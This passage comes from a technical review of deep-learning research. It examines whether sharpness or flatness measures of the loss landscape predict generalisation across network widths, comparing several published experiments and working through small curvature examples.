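| Measure | Coefficient with width | Pairs in which the wider network scores as sharper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.981 | 99 |
| Local-entropy gradient | 0.954 | 98 |
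| Low-pass filter measure | 0.874 | 94 |
| Measures based on the Hessian | near 0 | about 50 |

The three measures that fail badly almost just measure width. A measure that returned only the number of channels would use no information about the loss landscape, yet it would score −0.680 against the gap. Width could therefore account for most of the low-pass filter measure's score of −0.762.

The Hessian measures do not rise consistently with width, so they cannot predict a generalisation gap that falls as width increases. Wide networks are sharper than narrow ones only by the measures that add noise of the same size to every weight, which moves a network with more weights further. The claim that wide networks sit in sharper minima therefore depends on the choice of measure, and the experiment offers no independent way to decide which measure is right.

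The three measures that do rise with width also differ in how much they reveal about flatness. The PAC-Bayes measure may reflect only how far training moved the weights, and the local-entropy gradient is a questionable substitute for local entropy. The low-pass filter measure is the most direct evidence of the three because it is based on how the training loss changes when the weights move.

In this experiment, width predicted the gap better than any of the ten flatness measures. Always guessing that the wider network had the smaller gap would be right for 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 62 per cent for the best measure, the Fisher–Rao norm. Reversing the low-pass filter measure's ranking would order 88 per cent of the width pairs correctly, but it would get nearly all the batch-size pairs wrong.

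The reported coefficients are not quite consistent with each other. If the PAC-Bayes measure rises with width in 99 per cent of pairs and the gap falls with width in 84 per cent, then the measure and the gap disagree in at most 85 per cent of pairs. Their coefficient therefore can't be lower than about −0.70, but the reported figure is −0.836. The local-entropy gradient's coefficient is also below its limit (−0.817, against a limit of −0.73), while the low-pass filter measure's is within its limit (−0.762, against −0.81). Bisla and colleagues most likely grouped or averaged the runs differently in the two calculations. The direction of each relation is clear, but small differences between the coefficients mean little.

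Jiang and colleagues warn that a setting may drive both the measure and the gap, and this applies to the successes as well as the failures. A score of 0.996 for batch size shows that the low-pass filter measure and the gap move in the same direction when batch size changes, but not that one affects the other.

### Widths from 1 to 64

Another result in the same study seems to contradict the width column. Bisla and colleagues also trained networks with widths from 1 to 64 under label noise, replacing 20 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones. The error on held-out images followed the double-descent curve, and the low-pass filter measure followed the error. Its coefficient was 0.851, close to the Frobenius norm's 0.823. The PAC-Bayes measure and the local-entropy gradient had coefficients of 0.440 and −0.141.

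The low-pass filter measure ordered about 93 per cent of pairs correctly in this test and 12 per cent in the other, although width was the setting that changed in both. The tests differ in the range of widths, the labels and the quantity being predicted, and each difference helps explain the gap.

The widths in the main experiment all lie on one side of the interpolation threshold, but the range from 1 to 64 crosses it. A ResNet18 of width 1 has about 3,000 parameters, far too few to fit 50,000 images. The error changes a lot over the wider range, and a measure can track those large changes but fail to predict the small ones between widths 32 and 64.

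How much the difference in range explains depends on the spacing of the widths. If they doubled each time from 1 to 64, only one of the 21 pairs would lie between 32 and 64, and ordering it wrongly would barely lower the coefficient. If the widths were evenly spaced, about a quarter of all pairs would lie in that range. A coefficient of 0.851 means only 7 per cent of pairs are in the wrong order, so the measure would have to order at least 70 per cent of the wide pairs correctly. In that case the difference in range would not be enough, and something else must have changed how the measure behaves in wide networks.

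Label noise could have caused this. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that more label noise raised the error peak and moved it to larger widths in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 0, 10 and 20 per cent noise. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier research that also found a higher peak with more noise. A network near the threshold has barely enough parameters to memorise the wrong labels, and a wider one can memorise them more easily. With 20 per cent label noise, this effect of extra width may be large enough to lower the measure, despite whatever makes it rise with width on clean data.

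*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured how sharply the loss responds to changes to each training image rather than to the weights. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, this sharpness peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell quickly as the networks grew. The peak was much higher around images with wrong labels. These results support the account only indirectly, because smoothness around the images is not the same as flatness in the weights.

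The main experiment also scored the measures against the generalisation gap, whereas the label-noise test scored them against the error on held-out images. The difference hardly matters for networks that fit their training data, but it matters a great deal for those that don't, such as a tiny network with a high error and almost no gap. With wrong labels, the gap can even be negative. A network that learnt the true classes and ignored the wrong labels would have about 20 per cent training error and, if the held-out labels were correct, a much lower held-out error. Held-out error is the more sensible target here, but a score against it is not evidence that a measure predicts the gap.

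It also favours the low-pass filter measure for a reason unrelated to flatness, because the measure includes the loss before noise is added. A network that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. A little noise hardly changes this, so the network scores about 2.3 even though its surroundings are flat. A network whose loss rises from 0.01 to 1.5 under noise is in a much sharper place but scores lower. Among networks too small to fit the data, the measure therefore partly reflects how badly they fit, and badly fitting networks also have high error on new images. In the main experiment, every network had almost the same loss before the noise, so the measure did not have this advantage.

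This cannot be the full explanation, because the Frobenius norm did nearly as well without including the loss. Its score suggests that the curvature at the minimum also rises and falls with the double-descent peak. The same norm scored 0.004 for width in the main experiment, which is consistent with curvature changing a lot around the threshold and little between widths of 32 and 64.

### The explanation and its premises

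Bisla and colleagues explain the width column by capacity. Wider networks have more of it, and the benefit can outweigh the harm of a sharper minimum. They offer this as an intuition, and none of their experiments tests it. The argument has three premises:

1. Wider networks end training in sharper minima.
2. Wider networks generalise better.
3. Sharpness still makes generalisation worse, but by less than the extra width improves it.

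The conclusion is that flatness cannot rank networks of different widths.

To see how the premises fit together, treat the generalisation gap G as a function of the width k and the sharpness s, where the sharpness itself changes with width. Widening the network then changes the gap in two ways:

dG/dk = ∂G/∂k + (∂G/∂s) × (ds/dk).

The first term on the right is the effect of width at fixed sharpness. The second is the effect of sharpness at fixed width, multiplied by the rate at which sharpness increases with width. The premise that wider networks reach sharper minima makes ds/dk positive, and the premise that they generalise better makes the total, dG/dk, negative. If sharpness harms generalisation, so that ∂G/∂s is positive, then the second term is positive, and ∂G/∂k must be negative and large enough to outweigh it. The third premise therefore adds only the assumption that sharpness is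 harmful, since the other two then imply that width more than makes up for the harm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling the width lowers the generalisation gap by 3 percentage points at equal sharpness, and that doubling the sharpness raises it by half a point at equal width. If a network of width 64 is four times as sharp as one of width 32, its extra width lowers the gap by 3 points and its extra sharpness raises it by 1, so its gap is 2 points smaller. Among networks of width 32, though, the sharper ones still have larger gaps. If the wider network were 128 times as sharp, its sharpness would raise the gap by 3.5 points, and the narrower one would generalise better. A wide network in a sharp minimum can therefore generalise better than a narrow one in a flatter minimum, but only if the effect of width outweighs the effect of sharpness.

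The best-supported premise is that wider networks generalise better, which held in 84 per cent of pairs. This applies to widths from 32 to 64. The range matters because, as the double-descent test shows, widening a small network towards the interpolation threshold can worsen its generalisation. Wider networks have sharper minima on the three measures that use fixed-size noise, but not on the Hessian measures.

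The width results do not directly support the premise that sharpness harms generalisation. The nearest evidence is in the columns for batch size and momentum, where the networks had the same width and those with a higher low-pass filter measure almost always had a larger generalisation gap. The premise predicts this, but batch size or momentum could be affecting the gap other than through sharpness.

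A coefficient of −0.762 has at least two other explanations. Sharpness may have no effect on generalisation (∂G/∂s is zero), and wide networks may generalise better for reasons unrelated to the loss landscape. Alternatively, wide networks may not really be sharper. Fixed-size noise may disturb a wide network more simply because it has more weights, in which case measured sharpness would rise with width even if the minimum were just as flat in every sense that matters for generalisation. The Hessian results give some support to this second explanation.

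The word "capacity" adds another assumption, because the experiment varied width and did not measure capacity. All three widths could already fit nearly all the training images, so the wider networks' advantage did not come from fitting data that the narrower ones couldn't. If capacity helped, it must have done so in some other way.

If wider networks score as sharper on some measure and also generalise better, that measure will rank the widths backwards, whether sharpness is harmful, harmless or an artefact of the measurement. The failure of the low-pass filter measure between widths 32 and 64 is therefore well established for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, even though the reason for it is not. The claim that flatness cannot rank networks of different widths is broader than this evidence supports, because it covers every possible measure of flatness. The experiment tested particular measures over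 a twofold range of widths, and two of them did well over a larger range with noisy labels.

The three explanations make different predictions. If capacity outweighs sharpness, flattening the minimum of a wide network without changing its width should shrink its generalisation gap. If sharpness is harmless, flattening should leave the gap unchanged. If the rise in sharpness is an artefact, a measure that accounts for the number and size of the weights should no longer rank the wide networks as sharper, and might correctly order the widths by generalisation gap.

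## What other large studies found when width changed

The reversed ranking of widths comes from one architecture, one dataset and a twofold range of widths, so it could be specific to that experiment. Four other studies tested how well sharpness measures predict generalisation in image classifiers of different widths, and found correlations ranging from strongly negative to almost perfect.

### Little to predict in 2,187 networks

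Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each. Each network was a stack of two, four or eight similar convolutional blocks with 192, 384 or 768 channels. These sizes imply that the smallest network has about half a million weights and the largest about 47 million, a far wider range than in the ResNet18 experiment. Training stopped at a loss of 0.01, which more than 95 per cent of the networks reached.

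Each network's sharpness was measured by the largest disturbance of its weights that kept the training error at or below 10 per cent. A network that tolerates only a small disturbance counts as sharp. The disturbance was either random noise or a step in the worst direction. Some versions also multiply by the size of the weights, as the PAC-Bayes bound does, and magnitude-aware versions scale the disturbance of each weight to that weight's size.

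| Measure | Coefficient for width | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction, magnitude-aware | 0.269 | 63 |
| Worst direction | 0.263 | 63 |
| Random noise, magnitude-aware | 0.195 | 60 |
| Worst direction, times weight size | 0.185 | 59 |
| Random noise | 0.056 | 53 |
| PAC-Bayes, distance from zero | −0.086 | 46 |
| PAC-Bayes, distance from starting weights | −0.142 | 43 |
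| Parameter count | −0.171 | 41 |

The gap did not change consistently with width, so there was little to predict. Among pairs of networks that differed only in width, the wider one had the smaller gap in 59 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in the ResNet18 experiment. The 59 per cent is calculated from the score for the parameter count, which was −0.171. The parameter count always ranks the wider network as worse, so always guessing the opposite would score 0.171.

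Jiang and colleagues also built a benchmark that ranks networks by their true generalisation gaps after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It scored 0.717 for depth and 0.360 for width. If all depth pairs differed by one fixed amount and all width pairs by another, these scores would correspond to differences of about 3 and 1.3 percentage points. Single training runs can easily differ by about a point by chance, so chance may have largely determined which network had the larger gap in many of the width pairs.

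Even so, some measures were informative. A measure that only rose or fell with width would score −0.171 or 0.171, while the best measure in the table scored 0.269. The lead held over five runs of the whole experiment, in which the magnitude-aware worst-direction measure averaged 0.242 for width (standard deviation 0.020) and guessing by width averaged 0.149 (standard deviation 0.018). In the ResNet18 experiment, however, no flatness measure did better than guessing by width.

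The negative scores seem to come from the size of the weights rather than flatness. The weight norm (the distance of the weights from zero) scored −0.170 by itself, almost the same as the parameter count, which suggests that it grew with width in nearly every group of networks. Multiplying the random-noise measure by the weight norm lowered its score from 0.056 to −0.086. Multiplying by the distance from the starting weights instead lowered it further, to −0.142. The same kind of scaling lowered the worst-direction measure's score by less, from 0.263 to 0.185.

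On a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), guessing by width scored only 0.048, while the magnitude-aware worst-direction measure scored 0.268, much as before. Scores fell further when Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01. For width on CIFAR-10, the worst-direction measure then scored 0.007 and the magnitude-aware random-noise measure scored −0.131. Guessing by width also fell, to 0.039, so the measures did worse partly because there was even less to predict. The search for the largest tolerable disturbance may also work badly for networks that have not finished fitting their training data. A network with a loss of 0.1 may already misclassify several per cent of its training images, which uses up part of the 10 per cent allowance before any disturbance. The result then depends partly on how well the network fits, not only on how flat the loss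 is around it.

### What averages can hide

A single-setting coefficient is an average over hundreds of small groups. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that such an average is the wrong way to judge a theory of generalisation, because a measure that works on average can still fail completely in particular situations.

They trained the same type of network on 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN) and training-set size, using ten random seeds for each. The widths ran from 200 to 400 channels in steps of 50, and training again stopped at a loss of 0.01. Each comparison is between two combinations that differ in only one setting, such as 200 against 300 channels. Ten networks on each side give 100 pairs. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks wrongly, with more weight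 on pairs whose gaps clearly differ. It is the Kendall coefficient rescaled to run from 0 (every pair right) to 1 (every pair wrong).

Suppose two measures are each tested in 100 comparisons. The first ranks 80 per cent of the pairs correctly in every comparison. The second ranks every pair correctly in 80 comparisons and every pair wrongly in the other 20. Both have an average sign-error of 0.2, equivalent to a coefficient of 0.6. But the first measure's errors look like noise, while the second fails in a specific set of comparisons that someone could find and explain. The worst sign-error over all comparisons shows this difference, because it is 0.2 for the first measure and 1 for the second.

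Dziugaite and colleagues computed this worst case for 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. When only width changed, the worst sign-error was close to 1 for every measure, so each measure ranked the networks in the wrong order almost every time for at least one change of width.

How much this says about width depends on their noise filter. They measured each network's gap on 10,000 test images, which leaves some sampling error, and they wanted to ignore differences that could be due to it. If *d* is the measured difference between two gaps and *m* is the number of test images, they kept a pair only when

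(1 − 2 exp(−*md*²/2))² > 0.5.

With *m* = 10,000, the difference had to exceed about 2 percentage points. A comparison also needed enough surviving pairs to count as at least 12 independent ones. Of 4,000 width comparisons, 328 passed, or 8.2 per cent. Five widths and 200 combinations of the other settings make only 2,000 comparisons, so the total evidently counts each one in both directions, which means 164 distinct comparisons passed. Dziugaite and colleagues say the number is low because all their networks had far more parameters than they needed, so changing the width hardly changed the gap.

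The filter is strict because it relies on an inequality that holds for any error rate, even the least favourable. For two networks with test errors near 10 per cent, the difference measured on 10,000 sampled images has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. A difference of 1.5 points is therefore probably real, yet the filter drops it. It would also have dropped the typical width difference of 1.3 points estimated above for the networks of Jiang and colleagues. The comparisons that remain are the unusual ones in which width had a large effect on test error.

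The worst case is also a harsh standard, because a single comparison decides it. The 100 pairs in that comparison come from only 20 networks, so a few odd training runs could make a measure fail. But at least one measure failed in a clear pattern. On SVHN alone, the PAC-Bayes measure with distance from zero had a sign-error above 0.01 in just 16 width comparisons, all involving the shallowest networks, trained with the higher learning rates on fewer than 50,000 images. Its success in the other surviving SVHN comparisons is notable because it ranked widths backwards in the ResNet18 experiment.

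Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether averaging hides failures. They pooled all comparisons that made the same change, such as going from two blocks to three, regardless of the other settings. The worst sign-error of some measures, including the magnitude-aware random-noise measure, then fell well below 1, although only the amount of averaging had changed.

Their results do not show a general reversal for width. On CIFAR-10, most measures did poorly on average when width changed. The magnitude-aware random-noise measure was among the few that did better, which agrees with the 0.195 that Jiang and colleagues found for it. A worst sign-error near 1 means no measure is reliable for every change of width, a weaker finding than the reversal in the ResNet18 experiment.

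### Random labels and hidden units

Neyshabur and colleagues varied the size of the training set in their random-label test, although their wording suggests that they varied the size of the network. They write that sharpness ranked "bigger networks" correctly and failed for those "of smaller size", but they trained one VGG network (a plain deep convolutional classifier) on subsets of CIFAR-10 throughout. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) also describes the test as a comparison across dataset sizes.

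On this reading, sharpness failed to predict generalisation with few training images but succeeded with many. On small subsets, the random-label network was the less sharp of the two. On larger subsets it was the sharper, as the flat-minima idea predicts. This may be because a large network can easily memorise a few random labels, but each additional one is harder to fit. Both networks had the same architecture, so the result does not concern width.

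Neyshabur and colleagues varied width in a different experiment. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, until the loss fell below 0.0001. About 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and the test error kept falling as they added more. They then compared the networks on the two parts of the PAC-Bayes bound together, the rise in loss under noise and the distance term. Up to 128 hidden units, wider networks did better on this joint measure, in line with their lower test error. Beyond 128 units, the test error kept falling but the measure stopped improving.

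The low-pass filter measure behaved similarly in the ResNet18 study. It worked over a range that included networks barely able to fit the data, but failed among networks with much more capacity than they needed. The noise in the MNIST experiment was partly scaled to the size of each weight, so scaling noise this way does not guarantee that networks will be ranked correctly either.

Several measures built from the size of the weights fell with width up to 128 units, as the test error did. They stopped tracking it at about that width, and two of them began to rise. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that none of the measures they examined could explain all their observations.

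### A strong width effect in VGG networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2022) report the clearest positive results in *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*. They trained 243 variants of VGG-13, a 13-layer VGG network, on CIFAR-10, using three values each for depth, width, learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They included several of the measures that Jiang and colleagues had used, so the results can be compared directly. The table also gives scores from the ResNet18 experiment for the measures tested in both.

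| Measure | Jiang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Bisla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, distance from zero | −0.086 | −0.575 | −0.836 |
| Worst direction, times weight size | 0.185 | −0.533 | – |
| Random noise, magnitude-aware | 0.195 | 0.564 | – |
| Worst direction, magnitude-aware | 0.269 | 0.495 | – |
| Trace of the Hessian | – | 0.687 | 0.158 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.177 | 0.921 | 0.238 |

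In all three experiments, the PAC-Bayes measure has a negative width coefficient and the Fisher–Rao norm has a positive one. The Fisher–Rao norm is not a reliable predictor in general, though, because its depth coefficient in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues was −0.553, which means it ranked 78 per cent of the depth pairs wrongly.

Kim and colleagues also tested their own measure, connectivity sharpness, which adds up how strongly the outputs respond when each weight changes in proportion to its size. It scored 0.978 for width, which means it ordered about 99 per cent of the pairs correctly. The result comes from only 81 groups of three networks and needs to be repeated independently. But a score this high requires the gaps at different widths to differ by much more than the noise between training runs, so width evidently mattered much more in these networks than in those of Jiang and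 colleagues.

Of the ten measures that Kim and colleagues scored, only the two that multiply by the size of the weights had negative coefficients for width, and the same was true for depth. They attribute this to the weight-size term, which they say interferes when the number of parameters changes. Jiang and colleagues' results support this explanation, since removing the term raised the width score of both measures.

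### Newer work

More recent papers are more cautious about the measures but add little evidence about width. The 2026 paper on sharpness and complexity notes that the two measures in which Jiang and colleagues combined sharpness with weight size scored only 0.360 and 0.398, averaged over all seven settings. It proposes treating sharpness and complexity as two separate numbers instead of merging them in a fixed formula. This fits the width results, because the formula combines a quantity that may fall as width grows and one that seems to rise. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

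*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) varies width, using networks with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units per layer. It predicts sharpness at the end of training, not the generalisation gap, so its results don't show whether sharpness is related to performance on new data. In a small experiment on 100 images of cats and dogs, the correlation between predicted and actual sharpness was at least 0.83 in every setting, and for most activation functions it rose with width. In five-layer networks with the SiLU function (a smooth relative of ReLU), for instance, it rose from 0.83 to 0.87 to 0.91.

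### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Widths | Training stopped at | Normalisation before measuring | Noise filter | Result for width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisla and colleagues | ResNet18, 32 to 64 | Loss of about 0.01 | Each filter divided by its norm | None | Strongly negative for fixed-size noise, near zero for the Hessian |
| Jiang and colleagues | 192 to 768 channels | Loss of 0.01 | Batch normalisation folded into the weights | None | Weakly positive, but negative for PAC-Bayes |
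| Dziugaite and colleagues | 200 to 400 channels | Loss of 0.01 | Batch normalisation folded into the weights | Yes, 8.2 per cent of comparisons kept | Every measure fails somewhere |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | One hidden layer, from under 128 to over 512 units | Loss below 0.0001 | None needed | None | Right up to 128 units, then wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | VGG-13, three widths | – | Built into the magnitude-aware measures | – | Positive, but negative with a weight-size term |

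The scores differ partly because width had a larger effect in one experiment than in the other. A measure that always rises with width would score −0.680 in the ResNet18 experiment but only −0.171 in the one by Jiang and colleagues, for the same mistake. The PAC-Bayes scores of −0.836 and −0.086 are therefore less far apart than they look. The effect was smaller in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues even though its widths covered a fourfold range, compared with a twofold range for ResNet18, so the type of network is a more likely reason. Two thirds of the networks of Jiang and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that this can change how the gap responds to other settings.

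Random variation between training runs puts pairs in an arbitrary order, which pushes a coefficient towards zero. So the lack of a noise filter can help explain why Jiang and colleagues found weak scores, but not why Bisla and colleagues found strongly negative ones.

The stopping rule cannot explain the conflict between these two experiments either, because both stopped training at a loss of about 0.01. It does make the MNIST result hard to compare with the others, because Jiang and colleagues' scores changed a lot when they stopped at a loss of 0.1.

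The weight-size term explains much of the conflict, but not all of it. The low-pass filter measure has no such term and still scored −0.762 in the ResNet18 experiment. The most similar measure in the study by Jiang and colleagues, plain random noise, also disturbs every weight by the same absolute amount, but it scored 0.056.

Two differences in method could matter here. Bisla and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every network and recorded the loss, while Jiang and colleagues adjusted the noise until the training error reached 10 per cent. A fixed amount may be mild for a narrow network and severe for a wide one. But if the loss rises smoothly, both methods should rank the networks similarly, so this difference is unlikely to be the full explanation. Bisla and colleagues also divided every filter by its norm before adding the noise, which changes the size of each weight relative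 to the noise by an amount that can depend on the number of weights in the filter.

The architectures also differ in that ResNet18 has connections that skip layers, which the networks of Jiang and colleagues lack. Computing both measures on the same set of networks, with and without filter normalisation, would separate these possibilities. The comparison would also be worth running on transformers, since all five experiments in the table used image classifiers.

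## Why a wider network can measure as sharper

Bisla and colleagues' explanation for their reversed ranking of widths assumes that wider networks end training in sharper minima. Their own data support this for some sharpness measures but not others. The table shows how often the wider of two otherwise identical ResNet18 networks scored as sharper.

| Measure | Coefficient with width | Pairs in which the wider network scores as sharper (%) |
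|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter measure | 0.874 | 94 |
| ε-sharpness | 0.147 | 57 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.029 | 51 |
| Largest eigenvalue | −0.063 | 47 |
| Trace | −0.127 | 44 |
| Effective dimensionality | −0.137 | 43 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | −0.226 | 39 |

As networks get wider, the curvature at the minimum hardly changes, but the loss under random noise almost always rises. An explanation of measured sharpness has to account for both.

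### Counting directions

A wider network has more weights to disturb. At σ = 0.01, the total length of the noise (about σ√n for n weights) is about 17 for the ResNet18 of width 32 and about 33 for width 64.

The full weight vector is also longer in the wider network, so it is fairer to compare one filter at a time. After normalisation, every filter has a length of about 1. In the last group of layers, most filters have nine weights for each of 8k input channels, where k is the width, which makes 2,304 weights at width 32 and 4,608 at width 64. The noise on such a filter has a length of about 0.48 at width 32 and 0.68 at width 64. Doubling the width therefore lengthens the noise by a factor of √2 while the filter stays the same length.

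This calculation uses only the shape of Bisla and colleagues' network and the size of their noise, but the calculation itself is not theirs. It has a serious limit, because a long disturbance is not necessarily damaging.

For one input x, a filter w outputs the product w·x, which equals |w||x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. The noise adds an error whose standard deviation is σ|x|, however many weights there are. For a filter of length 1, the typical relative error is therefore

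σ|x| / (|x| |cos θ|) = σ / |cos θ|.

The number of weights has dropped out. If the cosine is 0.2, the error is 5 per cent of the output at either width.

Width matters here only if it changes the alignment between filters and their inputs. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√n, which is 0.021 for 2,304 weights and 0.015 for 4,608. At those cosines, the relative errors are 0.48 and 0.68, the same as the noise lengths. So counting directions gives the right answer for a filter that matches its input no better than chance, as is roughly the case at the start of training. Training turns filters towards patterns in their inputs, but Bisla and colleagues did not measure by how much.

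If a network is widened by duplicating every input channel of a filter and every weight that reads from it, the filter and its input both become √2 times longer, their product doubles, and the cosine between them stays the same. After normalisation, the noise on the filter is √2 times longer, but the relative error in the output is unchanged. A wider network is therefore more fragile under fixed-size noise only if its extra channels are not copies and each filter matches its input less closely as a result. That is plausible for real networks, but it needs measuring.

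### Why the trace might miss the rise

All the networks had nearly the same training loss, so if the average rise in loss were exactly σ²/2 times the trace, the trace and the low-pass filter measure would rank them almost identically. There are two likely reasons why they did not.

One explanation is that Bisla and colleagues estimated the trace from 100 eigenvalues, for networks with millions of weights. The invented figures below show how much of the trace that could leave out.

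| | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 million | 11.2 million |
| Sum of the 100 largest eigenvalues | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sum of all the others, at 0.0002 each | 560 | 2,240 |
| Full trace | 1,560 | 3,240 |
| Average rise in loss at σ = 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The sum of the 100 largest eigenvalues is the same for both networks, although the wider network's loss rises twice as much under noise. The Frobenius norm would also be almost the same for both, even though Bisla and colleagues estimated it with random vectors that reach every direction. The norm is computed from the squares of the eigenvalues, and if the 100 largest are 10 each, their squares add up to 10,000, while the squares of all the others add up to less than 1.

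This explanation is uncertain. The algorithm they used can also estimate the whole spectrum if they weight each computed value by the share of directions it represents, and they do not say whether they did this.

The other reason is the size of the noise. Bisla and colleagues chose σ = 0.01 because it raised the loss by about 0.1, ten times the starting training loss of 0.01. The Hessian describes the loss close to the minimum, but the curvature of cross-entropy loss grows as a network moves away and becomes less confident. If p is the probability of the correct class, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score is p(1 − p). At a loss of 0.01, where the Hessian is measured, a typical p is 0.99 and the second derivative is 0.0099. At a loss of 0.11, which the noise produces, a typical p is 0.90 and the second derivative is 0.093, more than nine times as large.

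Repeating the low-pass measurement with much smaller noise would distinguish between the two reasons. If the measure still rose with width, the 100 eigenvalues must have missed some curvature. If the rise disappeared, σ = 0.01 was too large for the formula to hold.

### One function at two widths

If wide networks do have extra curvature, width itself need not be the cause. The two-weight ReLU network used earlier to explain rescaling shows why. It trains on a single example, and at u = v = 1 the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 2.

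Now replace the unit with N units, whose outputs add up to Σ uⱼvⱼ. At a minimum this sum equals 1. The slope of the output is vⱼ along input weight j and uⱼ along output weight j, and for this loss the only non-zero eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of all the slopes:

curvature = Σ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

Four copies of the original unit can share its work in different ways:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Curvature | Average rise in loss at σ = 0.1 |
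|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.01005 |
| Four units, uneven | 1 | 1/4 | 4.25 | 0.02145 |
| Four units, even | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.01020 |

All three networks compute the same function. The even version is exactly as sharp as the single unit, but the uneven version is more than twice as sharp. With 1,000 copies, the curvature would still be 2 for the even version but about 1,000 for the uneven one.

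No arrangement has lower curvature than the even one. Since uⱼ² + vⱼ² is never smaller than 2uⱼvⱼ, the curvature is at least 2 × Σ uⱼvⱼ = 2. The flattest minimum is therefore equally flat at every width, and there is no upper limit on how sharp a minimum can be. Sharpness depends on how large the weights are on each side of the units, so width alone does not make a network sharp.

The last column contains a small trace of the direction count. As long as the noise doesn't switch a unit off, the exact average rise in loss is

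(σ²/2) × curvature + Nσ⁴/2.

The second term depends on the number of units and not on the curvature. For four units it is only 0.0002. It grows when the noise is large compared with the individual weights. In the even arrangement every weight is 1/√N, and once σ is that large, the second term is half the size of the first. (With noise that large some ReLU units would switch off, so this comparison is exact only for units without the ReLU.)

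Dividing each filter by its norm, as Bisla and colleagues did, removes the difference between the two four-unit networks, giving both a curvature of 1.25. But the single unit still has a curvature of 2, so normalising filters does not make networks of different widths comparable, even when they compute the same function. In this example the wider network comes out flatter, the opposite of the low-pass filter result for ResNet18.

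The same pattern holds in larger networks. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, give the trace of the Hessian for a network with two layers of linear units trained on squared error. It is

(sum of squared output weights) × (total variance of the inputs) + (number of outputs) × (average squared activity of the hidden layer).

If the width doubles and every hidden unit stays as active as before, the second term doubles, even if the output weights shrink to keep the function unchanged. This is the uneven arrangement on a larger scale. If the activity of each unit instead falls by a factor of √2, the second term does not change.

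### Placing a narrow network inside a wide one

Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, studied this kind of widening in general. They considered three ways to add units to a layer without changing the network's function:

- **Unit replication** copies an existing unit and divides its output weight among the copies, as in the example above.
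- **Inactive units** have input weights that make their output zero on every training example, so their output weights can take any value.
- **Inactive propagation** gives the new units output weights of zero, so their input weights can take any value.

Whether a minimum of the narrow network stays a minimum in the wide one depends on how units are added. Fukumizu and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks, a minimum stays a minimum when the added units are inactive. Under mild conditions, replicating a unit turns it into a saddle point, where all the slopes are zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Training can then use the extra units to improve the fit.

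When the narrow network already has zero training error, no such improvement is possible, and every method gives a minimum. This case is closest to the large image classifiers in the experiments, which fit nearly all their training data. For ReLU networks with inactive units, the wide network's Hessian is then the narrow network's Hessian surrounded by zeros, so the largest eigenvalue, trace and Frobenius norm are unchanged. For replicated units, Fukumizu and colleagues found the same form of Hessian, but only after a change of coordinates. In the original weights, the curvature can still differ, as in the example, where the two values are 2 and 4.25.

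With smooth activation functions such as tanh, by contrast, the Hessian has an additional block for the new units, which can add curvature but can't remove any. Fukumizu and colleagues argue from PAC-Bayes bounds that this gives ReLU networks an advantage. With their choice of noise distributions, the bound for smooth networks has an extra term that grows in proportion to the number of surplus units.

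In another small test, they generated ten noisy training points from a network with one hidden unit, and trained networks with five hidden units until the squared error was below 10⁻²⁹. Then they added inactive units, perturbed every weight with fixed-size Gaussian noise, and measured the error on new data over 1,000 trials. The error grew with the number of added units for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks. The number of perturbed weights rose in both cases, so perturbing more weights did not always increase the error.

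These results show that flat wide minima exist, but not that training finds them. Trained wide networks are not usually narrow networks with idle units added.

### The limit set by the learning rate

Where training ends depends partly on where it begins. In the one-example network, gradient flow keeps uⱼ² − vⱼ² constant for each unit, as follows from a result of Du and colleagues. If all the weights start close to zero, uⱼ and vⱼ end up nearly equal in size, and the final curvature is about 2 at every width. If the input weights start at about 1 and the output weights start much smaller, the input weights never shrink much, and the final curvature is N or more.

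The finite step size of gradient descent also limits the curvature at which training can converge. On a parabola with curvature a and learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weight jumps across the minimum and lands further away each time. With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and training converges, while a learning rate of 0.11 gives −1.2 and training diverges.

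Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that this limit governs real networks trained on the whole training set at every step. They tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which they call the sharpness, without claiming that it is connected to generalisation. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, which they named progressive sharpening. It then hovered at or just above 2/η, a regime they called the edge of stability.

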